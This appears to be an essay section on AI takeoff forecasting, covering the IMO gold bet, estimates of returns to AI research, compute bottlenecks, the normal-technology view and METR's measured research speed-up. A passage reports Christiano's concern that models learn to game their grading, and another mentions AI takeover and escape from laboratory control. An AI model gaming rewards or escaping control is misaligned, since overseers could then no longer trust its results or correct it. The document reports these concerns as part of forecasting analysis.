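In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, which was just enough for gold according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano had promised to concede if anyone credibly announced such a performance by an AI built before July 15, 2025. The market resolved to yes, and he confirmed the result.

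The table shows how far each outcome should shift trust between the two men.

| Outcome | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Ratio | Trust in Yudkowsky, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 16% | 8% | 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky | 67% |
| No gold | 84% | 92% | 1.1 to 1 for Christiano | 48% |

A ratio of 2 is one bit of evidence, which is the credit Christiano had promised in advance. Both men expected no gold, so a gold was much stronger evidence than its absence would have been. It would take about eight similar forecasts favoring Christiano to offset this one.

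Even a ratio of 2 is probably too high for judging their views of AI as a whole. Neither had spent long on the question, and one commenter suggested trusting Yudkowsky only 1.05 times as much as before. Another commenter had put the chance of gold at 30%, based on little more than an intuition that winning gold would be easier than most people thought. The same calculation gives this person a ratio of almost 4 against Christiano, despite their having no theory of takeoff. The result favors people who expected rapid progress, including those who expected it to be smooth.

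Before the contest, Christiano guessed in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. These changes imply likelihood ratios of 2 and 2.3. He reasoned that gold would suggest takeoff depends more on how much effort people make than on slow, steady growth in model size. But he also warned that the result would be weak evidence on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had worked on proving theorems by machine and there was almost no trend to extend.

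The details of the result give even less support to a jump. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* had explained that a gold medal could mean very different things, depending on whether the problems suited machines. Afterwards, Epoch AI judged that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Google's systems had reached silver standard in July 2024. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026) reported that two Chinese companies had announced perfect scores that month. Silver, gold and a perfect score in successive years look more like the gradual climb through the human range that Christiano expected, though it came sooner than he thought likely.

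The medal was also a poor guide to how soon AI would do important mathematics. In July 2025, Litt (2025), a mathematician at the University of Toronto, wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon, noting that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. But he allowed that the remaining obstacles might soon fall, or might already have fallen. Sixteen months later, a mathematician at Anthropic proved the hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. This is strong evidence of fast progress. Calling it a discontinuity would require a scale that covers both Olympiad problems and the Riemann hypothesis, and Christiano and Yudkowsky had not agreed on one beforehand.

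### From 2040 to three years

Yudkowsky has not become less worried. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book about superintelligence called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His pessimism never depended entirely on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. In 2021 he said he expected everyone to die even if AI became dangerous through many small improvements by competing companies.

Christiano now expects danger much sooner than he once did. In early 2022 he gave transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2040. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, November 2026). He worries that training rewards AI models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. He was warning about when powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous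 it will be, not conceding that progress will jump.

It does fit badly with his old forecast about output. Suppose an AI takes over in November 2029 and explosive growth begins only afterwards. Output grew by less than 3% in the first of the four years before that date, so it would have to grow by about 25% a year from now on to double within the four years. A takeover that early would very probably count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's own test, even if every AI system on the way there was only slightly better than the last.

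## Returns to AI software research and the demand for extraordinary evidence

Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected AI to accelerate its own improvement but disagreed about how suddenly this would happen. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that the acceleration would last. He rejects the claim that self-improving machines will gain intelligence at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Some of its defenders expect a gap at least as wide as the one between the most intelligent human and a mouse. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

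Thorstad calls the claim extraordinary, meaning that it has a low prior probability, but he doesn't give a number. He names four obstacles that such growth would have to overcome.

### Obstacles to growth, and the replies

One obstacle to an intelligence explosion is that good ideas get harder to find. In the United States, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad argues that the problem gets harder no matter who works on it, so AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty. Defenders of an explosion can accept this. Thorstad notes that many of their growth models already include the rising difficulty, and predict an explosion only if research effort grows fast enough to outweigh it.

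Some of the evidence for this obstacle is also weaker than it looks. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalyzed Bloom and colleagues' data on US productivity. Productivity and the number of researchers rose so nearly in step that 67 years of data gave about as much information as three independent observations for separating the effects of research effort and rising difficulty. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity, in which case growth in that number would not show that ideas were getting harder to find.

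Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If engineers eliminate nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time and can't shorten the rest, it runs at most ten times as fast. A part of AI research that can't be sped up could limit the whole loop in the same way. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows that such a bottleneck need not stop an explosion. In that model, AI never takes over every research task, but progress can still accelerate without limit if the share left to humans falls fast enough.

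Physical limits will eventually end any growth. Thorstad points out that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. But better software does not require smaller transistors. Thorstad suspects that algorithms may be close to their limits too, because people have worked on them for so long. Language models have shown little sign of such a limit. Tadepalli uses one estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard halved every 8.4 months from 2012 to 2023.

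Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. This argument depends on the choice of scale, however, since chess ratings are logarithmic. Erdil and colleagues use a conversion in which about 99 rating points equal a doubling of software efficiency, so a linear rise in rating is exponential growth in efficiency. Changing the scale doesn't fully answer Thorstad, though, because none of these measures shows how much better a system has become at AI research.

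Thorstad lists the extraordinary nature of the claim as a separate reason for doubt. If the claim is improbable because of the four obstacles, this counts the same evidence twice. If it is improbable because such growth is rare, he needs a reference class and a count of how often such growth has occurred in it. He offers one main example, world population, whose growth accelerated for a long time and then slowed.

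### What his opponents got wrong

Thorstad next argues that the best-known philosophical defenses of the claim don't meet its burden of proof. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he cited Alan Turing, who helped create the computer even though Chalmers thought Turing's design ability was only slightly above average. Thorstad replies that one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

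Bostrom's model requires each improvement to make the next one easier. To support this, he supposed that capability had doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's Law and advances in software. Thorstad correctly objects that the effort was not constant, since doubling chip density took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

This defeats Bostrom's argument, but an intelligence explosion could still happen even if research gets harder. If researchers had improved in proportion to their chips, they would easily have outpaced the rising difficulty. Thorstad therefore has to show quantitatively that AI's contribution to research would grow more slowly than research gets harder.

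### The threshold at r = 1

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of useful work it does on a fixed set of chips. If AI does all the research, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. This is the same loop as with researchers who run on the chips they design, so the growth law again makes A's growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), where λ accounts for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. Progress therefore accelerates if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so if β is 1, it takes 0.87 times as long when λ is 1.2 and 1.15 times as long when λ is 0.8.

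| Doubling of efficiency | Months it takes if r = 1.2 | Months it takes if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 10.4 | 13.8 |
| 3rd | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| 5th | 6.9 | 20.9 |
| 10th | 3.4 | 41.8 |
| First ten together | 70 | 242 |

With r at 1.2, the formula reaches infinite efficiency after 7.7 years. With r at 0.8, software is about 46 times as efficient by then, and its growth is slowing. Neither path contains a jump, and after two years the gains are 4.5-fold and 3.7-fold, which would be hard to tell apart in noisy data.

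The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how strongly. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, uses a default r of 1.25, with λ at 0.4 and β at 0.32. With these values, each doubling in the loop above takes 0.95 times as long as the last. If the first doubling took one year, efficiency would become infinite only after 18.5 years, even though r is higher than in the table.

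### Measuring the returns in software

Dividing the two growth rates, as for chips, gives a reliable r only if technology and research effort have both grown steadily for a long time. Erdil and colleagues tried this method on Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year while the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23%, which gives an r of about 2.4. They then used 255 measurements of the program's strength and daily counts of the tests to fit a model with random shocks, which gave an r of 0.83, below the threshold.

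For four other kinds of software, they had little data beyond an average rate of progress, so they used Bayesian statistics to estimate r. They started with a very wide range of possible values, centered on 1, and narrowed it using the rate of progress and the number of people publishing in the field. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied the same approach to language models, measuring effort by published papers.

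| Field | Measure of research effort | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Tests per day | 0.83 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Linear programming, a way to find the best plan under constraints | Authors | 1.08 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.44 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error | Authors | 1.58 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.1–3.2 |
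| SAT solvers, which check whether logical conditions can all be true | Authors | 3.54 | 1.3–6.9 |

The high figure for SAT solvers is especially weak. It is based on an assumption that their efficiency doubled every two years, because a paper had found that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware, and Moore's Law gives hardware a two-year doubling. The low figure for chess is based on the best data, but effort is measured in tests, which use computing power, so the figure may reflect the returns to experiments more than the returns to thinking.

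Counting papers in one field also misses ideas from other fields. Ho and Whitfill cite the residual connection, a way of linking neural network layers, which came to language models largely from computer vision. A broader count that included universities would probably show effort growing more slowly, which would raise the estimate of r.

In a 2025 report for the research group Forethought on whether automating AI research would cause an explosion, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson also compared the speed of progress in several fields with the growth of research effort. Tadepalli gives their range for r as 1 to 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later produced a central estimate of 1.2, based on computer vision, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. These estimates are partly based on the same data on software progress, so they don't independently confirm one another.

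### Why an estimate near 1 refutes nobody

In October 2026 Tadepalli estimated r for AI at 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. To see how much that should change anyone's mind, suppose the true value is either 1.4, so that progress feeds on itself, or 0.7, so that it fades. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an estimate of 1.07 is only 1.3 times as likely if the true value is 1.4 as it is if the true value is 0.7. A skeptic who gave the higher value a 10% chance would raise that to 13%, and an enthusiast who gave it 90% would raise that to 92%.

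*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* similarly concludes from the earlier estimates that returns may be high enough for hyperbolic growth in software, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

The estimates weaken the case for calling an r above 1 extraordinary. The central estimate is above 1 in five of the six fields in the table. Researchers chose those fields partly because data existed, and most of the ranges extend below 1, but an outcome this common in the nearest available reference class shouldn't have a tiny prior probability.

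But Thorstad disputes a larger claim. For software to become a thousand times as efficient, r has to stay high enough through ten doublings, and an average over past progress can't show that it will. He can fairly say that nobody has met the burden of proof for such a long explosion, though his opponents can fairly reply that he hasn't shown that one is unlikely to start.

### More researchers, the same computers

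This assumes that more thinking is enough. AI researchers also have to test their ideas, and the best tests can take a lot of computing power. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but those researchers may have no more computing power for experiments.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, the same number that determined how far a few remaining human tasks could hold back the economy. Here it measures how easily extra research labor makes up for a shortage of computing. If L is labor, K is computing power for experiments and both have equal weight, research effort is

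S = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. The table shows how research effort changes as labor grows and K stays at 1.

| Labor | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

When σ is above 1, researchers can largely work around a shortage of experiments, for example by designing small experiments more carefully. When it is below 1, a fixed supply of experiments limits research effort, however much labor is added. Software progress then can't keep accelerating unless ideas get easier to find, in which case a fixed number of human researchers would also have caused an explosion.

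A ceiling on the speed of software progress can still be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a σ of about 0.83, at which unlimited superintelligent labor would speed up software progress about 30-fold at most. At that speed, ten years of progress would take four months. This would not be a self-sustaining explosion, and it would slow over time as further progress became harder.

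Even when σ = 1, which gives no ceiling, the condition is much stricter. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing takes about two-thirds of AI companies' research spending. If computing's weight in the formula is also two-thirds, doubling labor alone raises research effort by only 26%, and r has to exceed 3 instead of 1. Their central estimates of r for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning are all below 3.

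They also made an estimate from OpenAI's growth since late 2022 instead of counting papers. In continuously compounded rates per year, they put the growth of computing at 1.3, staff at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1. Weighting computing by 0.67 and staff by 0.33 gives

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

With computing power for experiments fixed, only about a third of that return remains.

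### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Computing had become much cheaper relative to wages, so they asked how strongly companies had shifted toward it. If computing and staff can easily replace each other, a company should buy far more computing per employee when the relative price of computing falls.

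The simple version of their model gives a σ of 2.58. At this value, halving the relative price of computing makes a company use about six times as much of it per employee, so extra AI labor could replace a good deal of computing.

The other version assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's best models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, even as each calculation got cheaper, but companies did not replace experiments with researchers. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate was not statistically different from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would not increase research output.

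The data can't show which version is right, partly because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing. Based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training in every year. The number of large experiments is research computing divided by training computing, so they effectively assumed that this number never changed. They acknowledge that this could badly distort the estimate near zero.

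The estimate favoring substitution is fragile too. It fell to 1.49 when the researchers used only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when they calculated computing prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the range in which the ceiling appears.

More efficient software might relieve the shortage by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If the same chips could run twice as many useful experiments each time efficiency doubled, labor and experiments would grow together, and the condition for an explosion would again be r above 1, whatever the value of σ. This fails if every experiment has to match the capability of the best models, because better algorithms also make those models more powerful. Much therefore depends on whether ideas that work in small experiments also work at full scale. AI that could predict this better than people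 can would ease the bottleneck.

Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to test whether limited computing would hold back AI software research. A company could give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how many improvements they find, or check whether algorithms developed in small training runs still help in large ones. Few organizations can afford the largest runs. But if researchers with a tenth of the usual computing found nearly as many improvements, that would be much stronger evidence against a computing bottleneck than another estimate from company accounts.

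### The estimate from October 2026

Tadepalli's estimate also changes the model by separating two kinds of improvement, efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much work AI does with a given amount of computing on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. The usual growth law adds up research effort, which implies that enough first-year students can replace any great researcher. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research.

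An explosion requires returns to research above 1 for both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves fast enough, AI does the tasks it can do almost for free, but progress is limited by how fast humans do the rest. If only capability improves fast enough, a fixed supply of AI labor is spread over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli measures capability using tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR records how long software and research tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only humans could do before. The central estimate for capability returns is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

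Efficiency is therefore the more likely bottleneck, and the figure of 1.07 quoted earlier measures its returns. Tadepalli gets this figure by combining four measurements of progress and dividing the result by the growth of research staff, about 2.4-fold a year. The measurements differ widely, as three of them show.

| What researchers measured | Efficiency gain per year | r it would imply alone |
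|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Computing needed to train a language model to a fixed standard | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Training improvements that help equally at any scale | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |

The last row comes from a study that retrained old models with and without particular innovations. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more as models get larger contributed a factor of 2,700, and changes that help equally at any size contributed a factor of only about 2.6. If that is right, most past software progress depended on growing computing power, and much less of it would continue on a fixed set of chips.

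Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and 49% produced an explosion. Tadepalli warns that this share is not a probability, because the inputs only span the published evidence. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which could lower the share, and AI that chooses research directions better than any human, which could raise it.

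In November, Davidson (2026) judged in *Updates from METR report* that new evidence of faster progress inside Anthropic made an explosion somewhat more likely. The evidence counts against the extreme view that extra labor barely helps unless computing grows faster too. But it doesn't test his preferred version of the bottleneck, in which computing caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. He thinks the question "could still go either way", and that AI progress will become much faster once AI does the research, even without an explosion.

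## Electricity and the view of AI as a normal technology

Even if AI research becomes much faster, the rest of the economy may not. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will take decades to transform work and output, however quickly research advances. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the essay in April 2025.

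Narayanan and Kapoor's reference class is general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, computers and the internet, which spread through the whole economy and make many further inventions possible. They use "normal" to mean that people can stay in control of AI and that it will spread at roughly the pace of earlier technologies. A normal technology can still be transformative, and they describe electricity and the internet as both.

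*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 general-purpose technologies, beginning with the domestication of plants and including the steam engine and the factory system. These three are among the inventions behind Hanson's farming and industrial growth modes. AI could therefore belong to this class and still change the world as much as farming did. The class is more useful as evidence about how long such a change takes than about how large it will be.

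### Four steps, each with its own pace

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of an AI method, the products that use it, and the changes people make to benefit from it. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, which have the same title as the essay.

| Step | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of a method | Large language models | The cost of computing, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
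| Innovation, or building a product | A code editor with AI built in | Making the product reliable in real use |
| Adoption | People using AI to make simple apps | Learning new habits and new risks |
| Diffusion | Software tailored to each person | Changing organizations, laws and customs |

Progress at one step doesn't automatically speed up the next. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, with each version gathering the data for a better one. But that took more than two decades, because developers couldn't let a car practice freely on public roads before it was safe. Companies also know many things that nobody has written down, so a product may need its own period of trial and error in each industry.

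Most tests of AI measure only the first step. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, which largely tests legal knowledge. A lawyer preparing a court filing also has to choose a strategy, and good lawyers may disagree about which is right. Narayanan and Kapoor think the work that would change a profession most is often the hardest to test.

Economic growth depends heavily on how fast the later steps happen. If AI doubled output, it would add about 1.7% a year to growth if the gain were spread evenly over 40 years, and 7.2% if it were spread over ten. The doubling would have to happen in less than three years to produce the 30% annual growth that Davidson considered.

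### Electricity's forty years

Thomas Edison's first central power station in New York began supplying customers in 1882. The economic historian Paul David, whose work Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, found that electric dynamos (machines that turn motion into electric current) were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years afterwards. The newsletter article *What Will the "Electrification" of AI Look Like?*, which reports an interview with the economist Avi Goldfarb, measures the delay by adoption instead. Edison patented his light bulb in 1880, but it took until 1925 for more than half of American homes and factories to have electricity.

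A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. When owners first switched to electricity, they could replace the engine with a motor and leave everything else in place. Baily and colleagues explain that even this helped, because wires usually wasted less energy than belts, but the gain was small compared with what came later.

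The larger gain came from redesigning the factory. With electric motors at the machines, owners could arrange the machines in the order the work passed through them. This required new buildings and new ways of controlling production, which each industry had to work out by experiment. Workers had more autonomy in the new factories, so firms also had to change how they hired and trained people.

Someone who had followed only the improvement of dynamos would have expected the gains far too early. But the 40-year delay is a single observation, and part of that time went into building power stations and running wires to customers. AI needs new data centers, but it reaches users over the existing internet. The time it takes to reorganize work is the part of the delay most likely to recur.

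Baily and colleagues also compare AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. An invention like the light bulb raises productivity growth only while it is spreading. One like the dynamo keeps growth higher for longer because it leads to other inventions, and one like the microscope improves research itself, which can raise growth for longer still. They conclude that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. If so, electricity is a good precedent for AI in offices and factories but a poorer one for AI in research.

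### The burden of proof in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor also object to basing policy on numerical probabilities of catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from the records of many similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and thousands of small impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable basis for estimating the risk of human extinction from AI. They argue that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, which people have proposed as reference classes, don't show whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

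The estimates vary widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. The median estimate from people with a strong record of forecasting other events was 0.38%.

Such a track record may not help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who knows the same probabilities but never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell from the scores which forecaster is better. The number is so large mainly because the two forecast different events, nearly all of them common. If both forecast the same events, each with a true probability between zero and 1%, about a thousand forecasts would be enough. But nobody has a thousand comparable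 forecasts about AI disasters, and skill at forecasting other events, such as bank failures, might not carry over to AI.

They conclude that "the burden of evidence is thus asymmetric". In their view, governments shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who uses a high estimate to argue for restricting AI has to justify it.

This burden of proof differs from the one in Bayes' theorem, which depends only on a claim's prior probability. It comes from a political principle about coercion, which someone can accept while thinking a catastrophe fairly likely. A simple cost-benefit calculation has no such asymmetry. If a restriction would cost 1% as much as the catastrophe it would prevent, it is worth having when the probability of the catastrophe is above 1%, and not otherwise. The experts' estimates fall on both sides of 1%.

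In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends using such probabilities in policy. Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and a reader of the original essay asked how they could know this if forecasts were so unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. The reader replied that those policies should also help if the risk is high.

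In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they made the standard more precise. A restriction needs a stronger justification if it anticipates harm that hasn't happened, if it falls on companies that aren't directly responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses normal lawmaking. They noted that their argument about slow adoption doesn't apply to misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganize an institution before doing damage. For misuse, they rely on resilience, such as better computer security in hospitals and closer screening of orders for biological materials.

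### What changed in November 2026

By late 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had founded a research organization with Rishi Bommasani and restated their position. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) rejects both the belief that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and the belief that technology must fit existing institutions.

| Subject | April 2025 | November 2026 |
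|---|---|---|
| AI as a technology | Normal, like electricity | A transformative general-purpose technology |
| AI that automates AI research | More likely to grow gradually than to arrive at a single moment | Serious enough to test for regularly |
| Pace of social change | Depends on people and organizations | The same |
| Favored protection against disaster | Resilience | The same, as part of a broad range of defenses |

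The change in the first row is smaller than it looks, because they had already called electricity transformative. Their attitude to automated research has changed more. In 2025 they wrote that the speed of progress in AI methods was "not directly relevant" to AI's effects on society, but measuring progress toward AI that improves itself is now the first item on their research agenda.

Kapoor and colleagues agree that clinical trials are a bottleneck for curing diseases with AI because they take years. A skeptic might conclude that cures won't come quickly, but Kapoor and colleagues start with the bottleneck and ask whether computer simulations or new rules could make testing faster. If people can shorten a delay on purpose, its past length becomes a weaker guide to the future.

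They remain doubtful about automated research in its present form. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks where success is easy to verify, which most tests use, and its results on open-ended work. In their first experiments, AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers clearly rejected. But much AI research is easy to check. Engineers can measure whether a change makes a model cheaper to train, so AI might speed up research considerably before it can write a good paper.

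### Does the delay carry over to AI?

One reason to expect a shorter delay is that AI can help with its own adoption. An AI model can write the software that connects it to a company's records and teach employees how to use it, whereas a dynamo couldn't redesign the factory around it. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that social media recommendation systems still needed a lot of hand-written code around the AI, sometimes about a million lines, but writing code is now one of the things AI does best. AI can do less to shorten delays in which people have to reach an agreement or wait for a result. If doctors need to know how patients are doing two years after a treatment, they still have to wait two years.

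AI also seems to be spreading faster than earlier technologies. About 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers reached 20% in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer was expensive while a chatbot costs little or nothing to try, and that the figures don't measure how many hours people spend using each. Someone who asks a chatbot one question counts as a user, much as a factory with a single light bulb would count as electrified. In the business evidence that Baily and colleagues collected in 2025, call-center workers became 14% more productive with an AI assistant, but 80% of the companies using generative AI in a McKinsey survey saw no tangible effect on their overall earnings. So early adoption has been fast, but its speed is weak evidence of how long businesses will take to reorganize around AI.

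Another objection is that slow adoption elsewhere need not slow an AI company's laboratory, because the company can reorganize its research around its own models without waiting for hospitals or courts to change. The essay *Lab vs. Life* compares *AI 2027*, a scenario in which researchers develop superintelligence in relative isolation, with Narayanan and Kapoor's normal-technology view, in which methods improve through repeated contact with real users.

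This objection doesn't contradict their economic forecast, which they say would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. But it means that the history of electricity can't show how capable AI will become, or how soon. They expect limits on both for separate reasons, including the cost of computing and the difficulty of learning about society without experimenting on people. The objection also applies more to their view of the risks than to their economic forecast, because they expect harm to come mainly from putting AI to use. An AI that escaped control inside a laboratory could do harm before any other organization had adopted it.

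Evidence that might settle the argument is hard to find in today's economy. According to Kapoor et al. (2025) in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, both camps expect AI to behave mostly like a normal tool until much stronger AI exists, if it ever does, and to keep failing at some routine tasks through at least 2029. Ordinary employment figures are therefore almost equally likely on either view. The critic oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that the normal-technology view is probably closer to right about the job market in 2035, but thinks it matters more whether AI will change what it means to be human.

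### Do believers in transformation have more to prove?

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, answer yes. These two political scientists at Georgetown University divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and skeptics. In their account, anyone who believes that human-level AI is near must defend three assumptions:

- Intelligence is possible outside biology, and people could recognize it.
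- History keeps following roughly the same process over the long term.
- Technology continues to improve exponentially.

If each assumption independently had an 80% chance of being true, there would be only a 51% chance that all three were. But the forecast doesn't need all three. An AI that did most people's jobs would transform society even if philosophers denied that it was intelligent. Yudkowsky doesn't need the second assumption, because he expects AI to break the pattern of history. The third doesn't have to hold for long either, because even slowing progress could reach human-level AI if the remaining distance is short.

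Fisher and Severini also cite evidence that research productivity has been halving about every 13 years, whereas they say transformationalists would expect it to double. Here they confuse research productivity with technological progress. Chips kept improving at a steady rate even as chip research became less productive, because companies hired more researchers.

Skeptical forecasts need support too, as Fisher and Severini recognize. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from the growth of coal mining, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. But Theodore Modis, a critic of such forecasts, fitted early data on internet use with a curve that levels off, and expected use to stop growing at around 72% of the population. In the United States it has passed 90%.

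Their argument is much stronger against people who call the transformation inevitable. No finite amount of evidence can raise a probability to 100% if it started lower, so nobody can meet the burden of proof for certainty, including certainty that AI will spread as slowly as electricity did. Someone who gives transformative AI a 30% chance this century has far less to prove.

Fisher and Severini have another reason for stressing the burden of proof. Companies and governments that think human-level AI is inevitable will race to build it first, and that race may be what brings it about. This is a good reason to challenge careless claims of inevitability, but the belief also makes the forecast more likely to come true, because it draws money and effort into building AI.

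## The measured speed-up of AI research in 2026

Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy need not delay research inside an AI company. In November 2026 METR, whose tests of task length Tadepalli used, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The report estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

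Forecasters can use this result without a reference class, because it comes from the trend they want to extend. They disagree about what caused the speed-up, whether the tests overestimate it, and how long it will last.

### Task lengths from 2019 to 2026

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that AI models are less likely to succeed at tasks that take skilled people longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it succeeds half the time.

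In METR's first analysis, the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. In the 2026 version, which has more long tasks, it has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold a year. We can also calculate rough doubling times from the estimates Understanding AI lists for several well-known models.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since the row above |
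|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

The longest horizons are the least certain. METR (2026) put the horizon of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, which equals 15 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. A single estimate this imprecise can't show whether a new model is half a year ahead of the trend.

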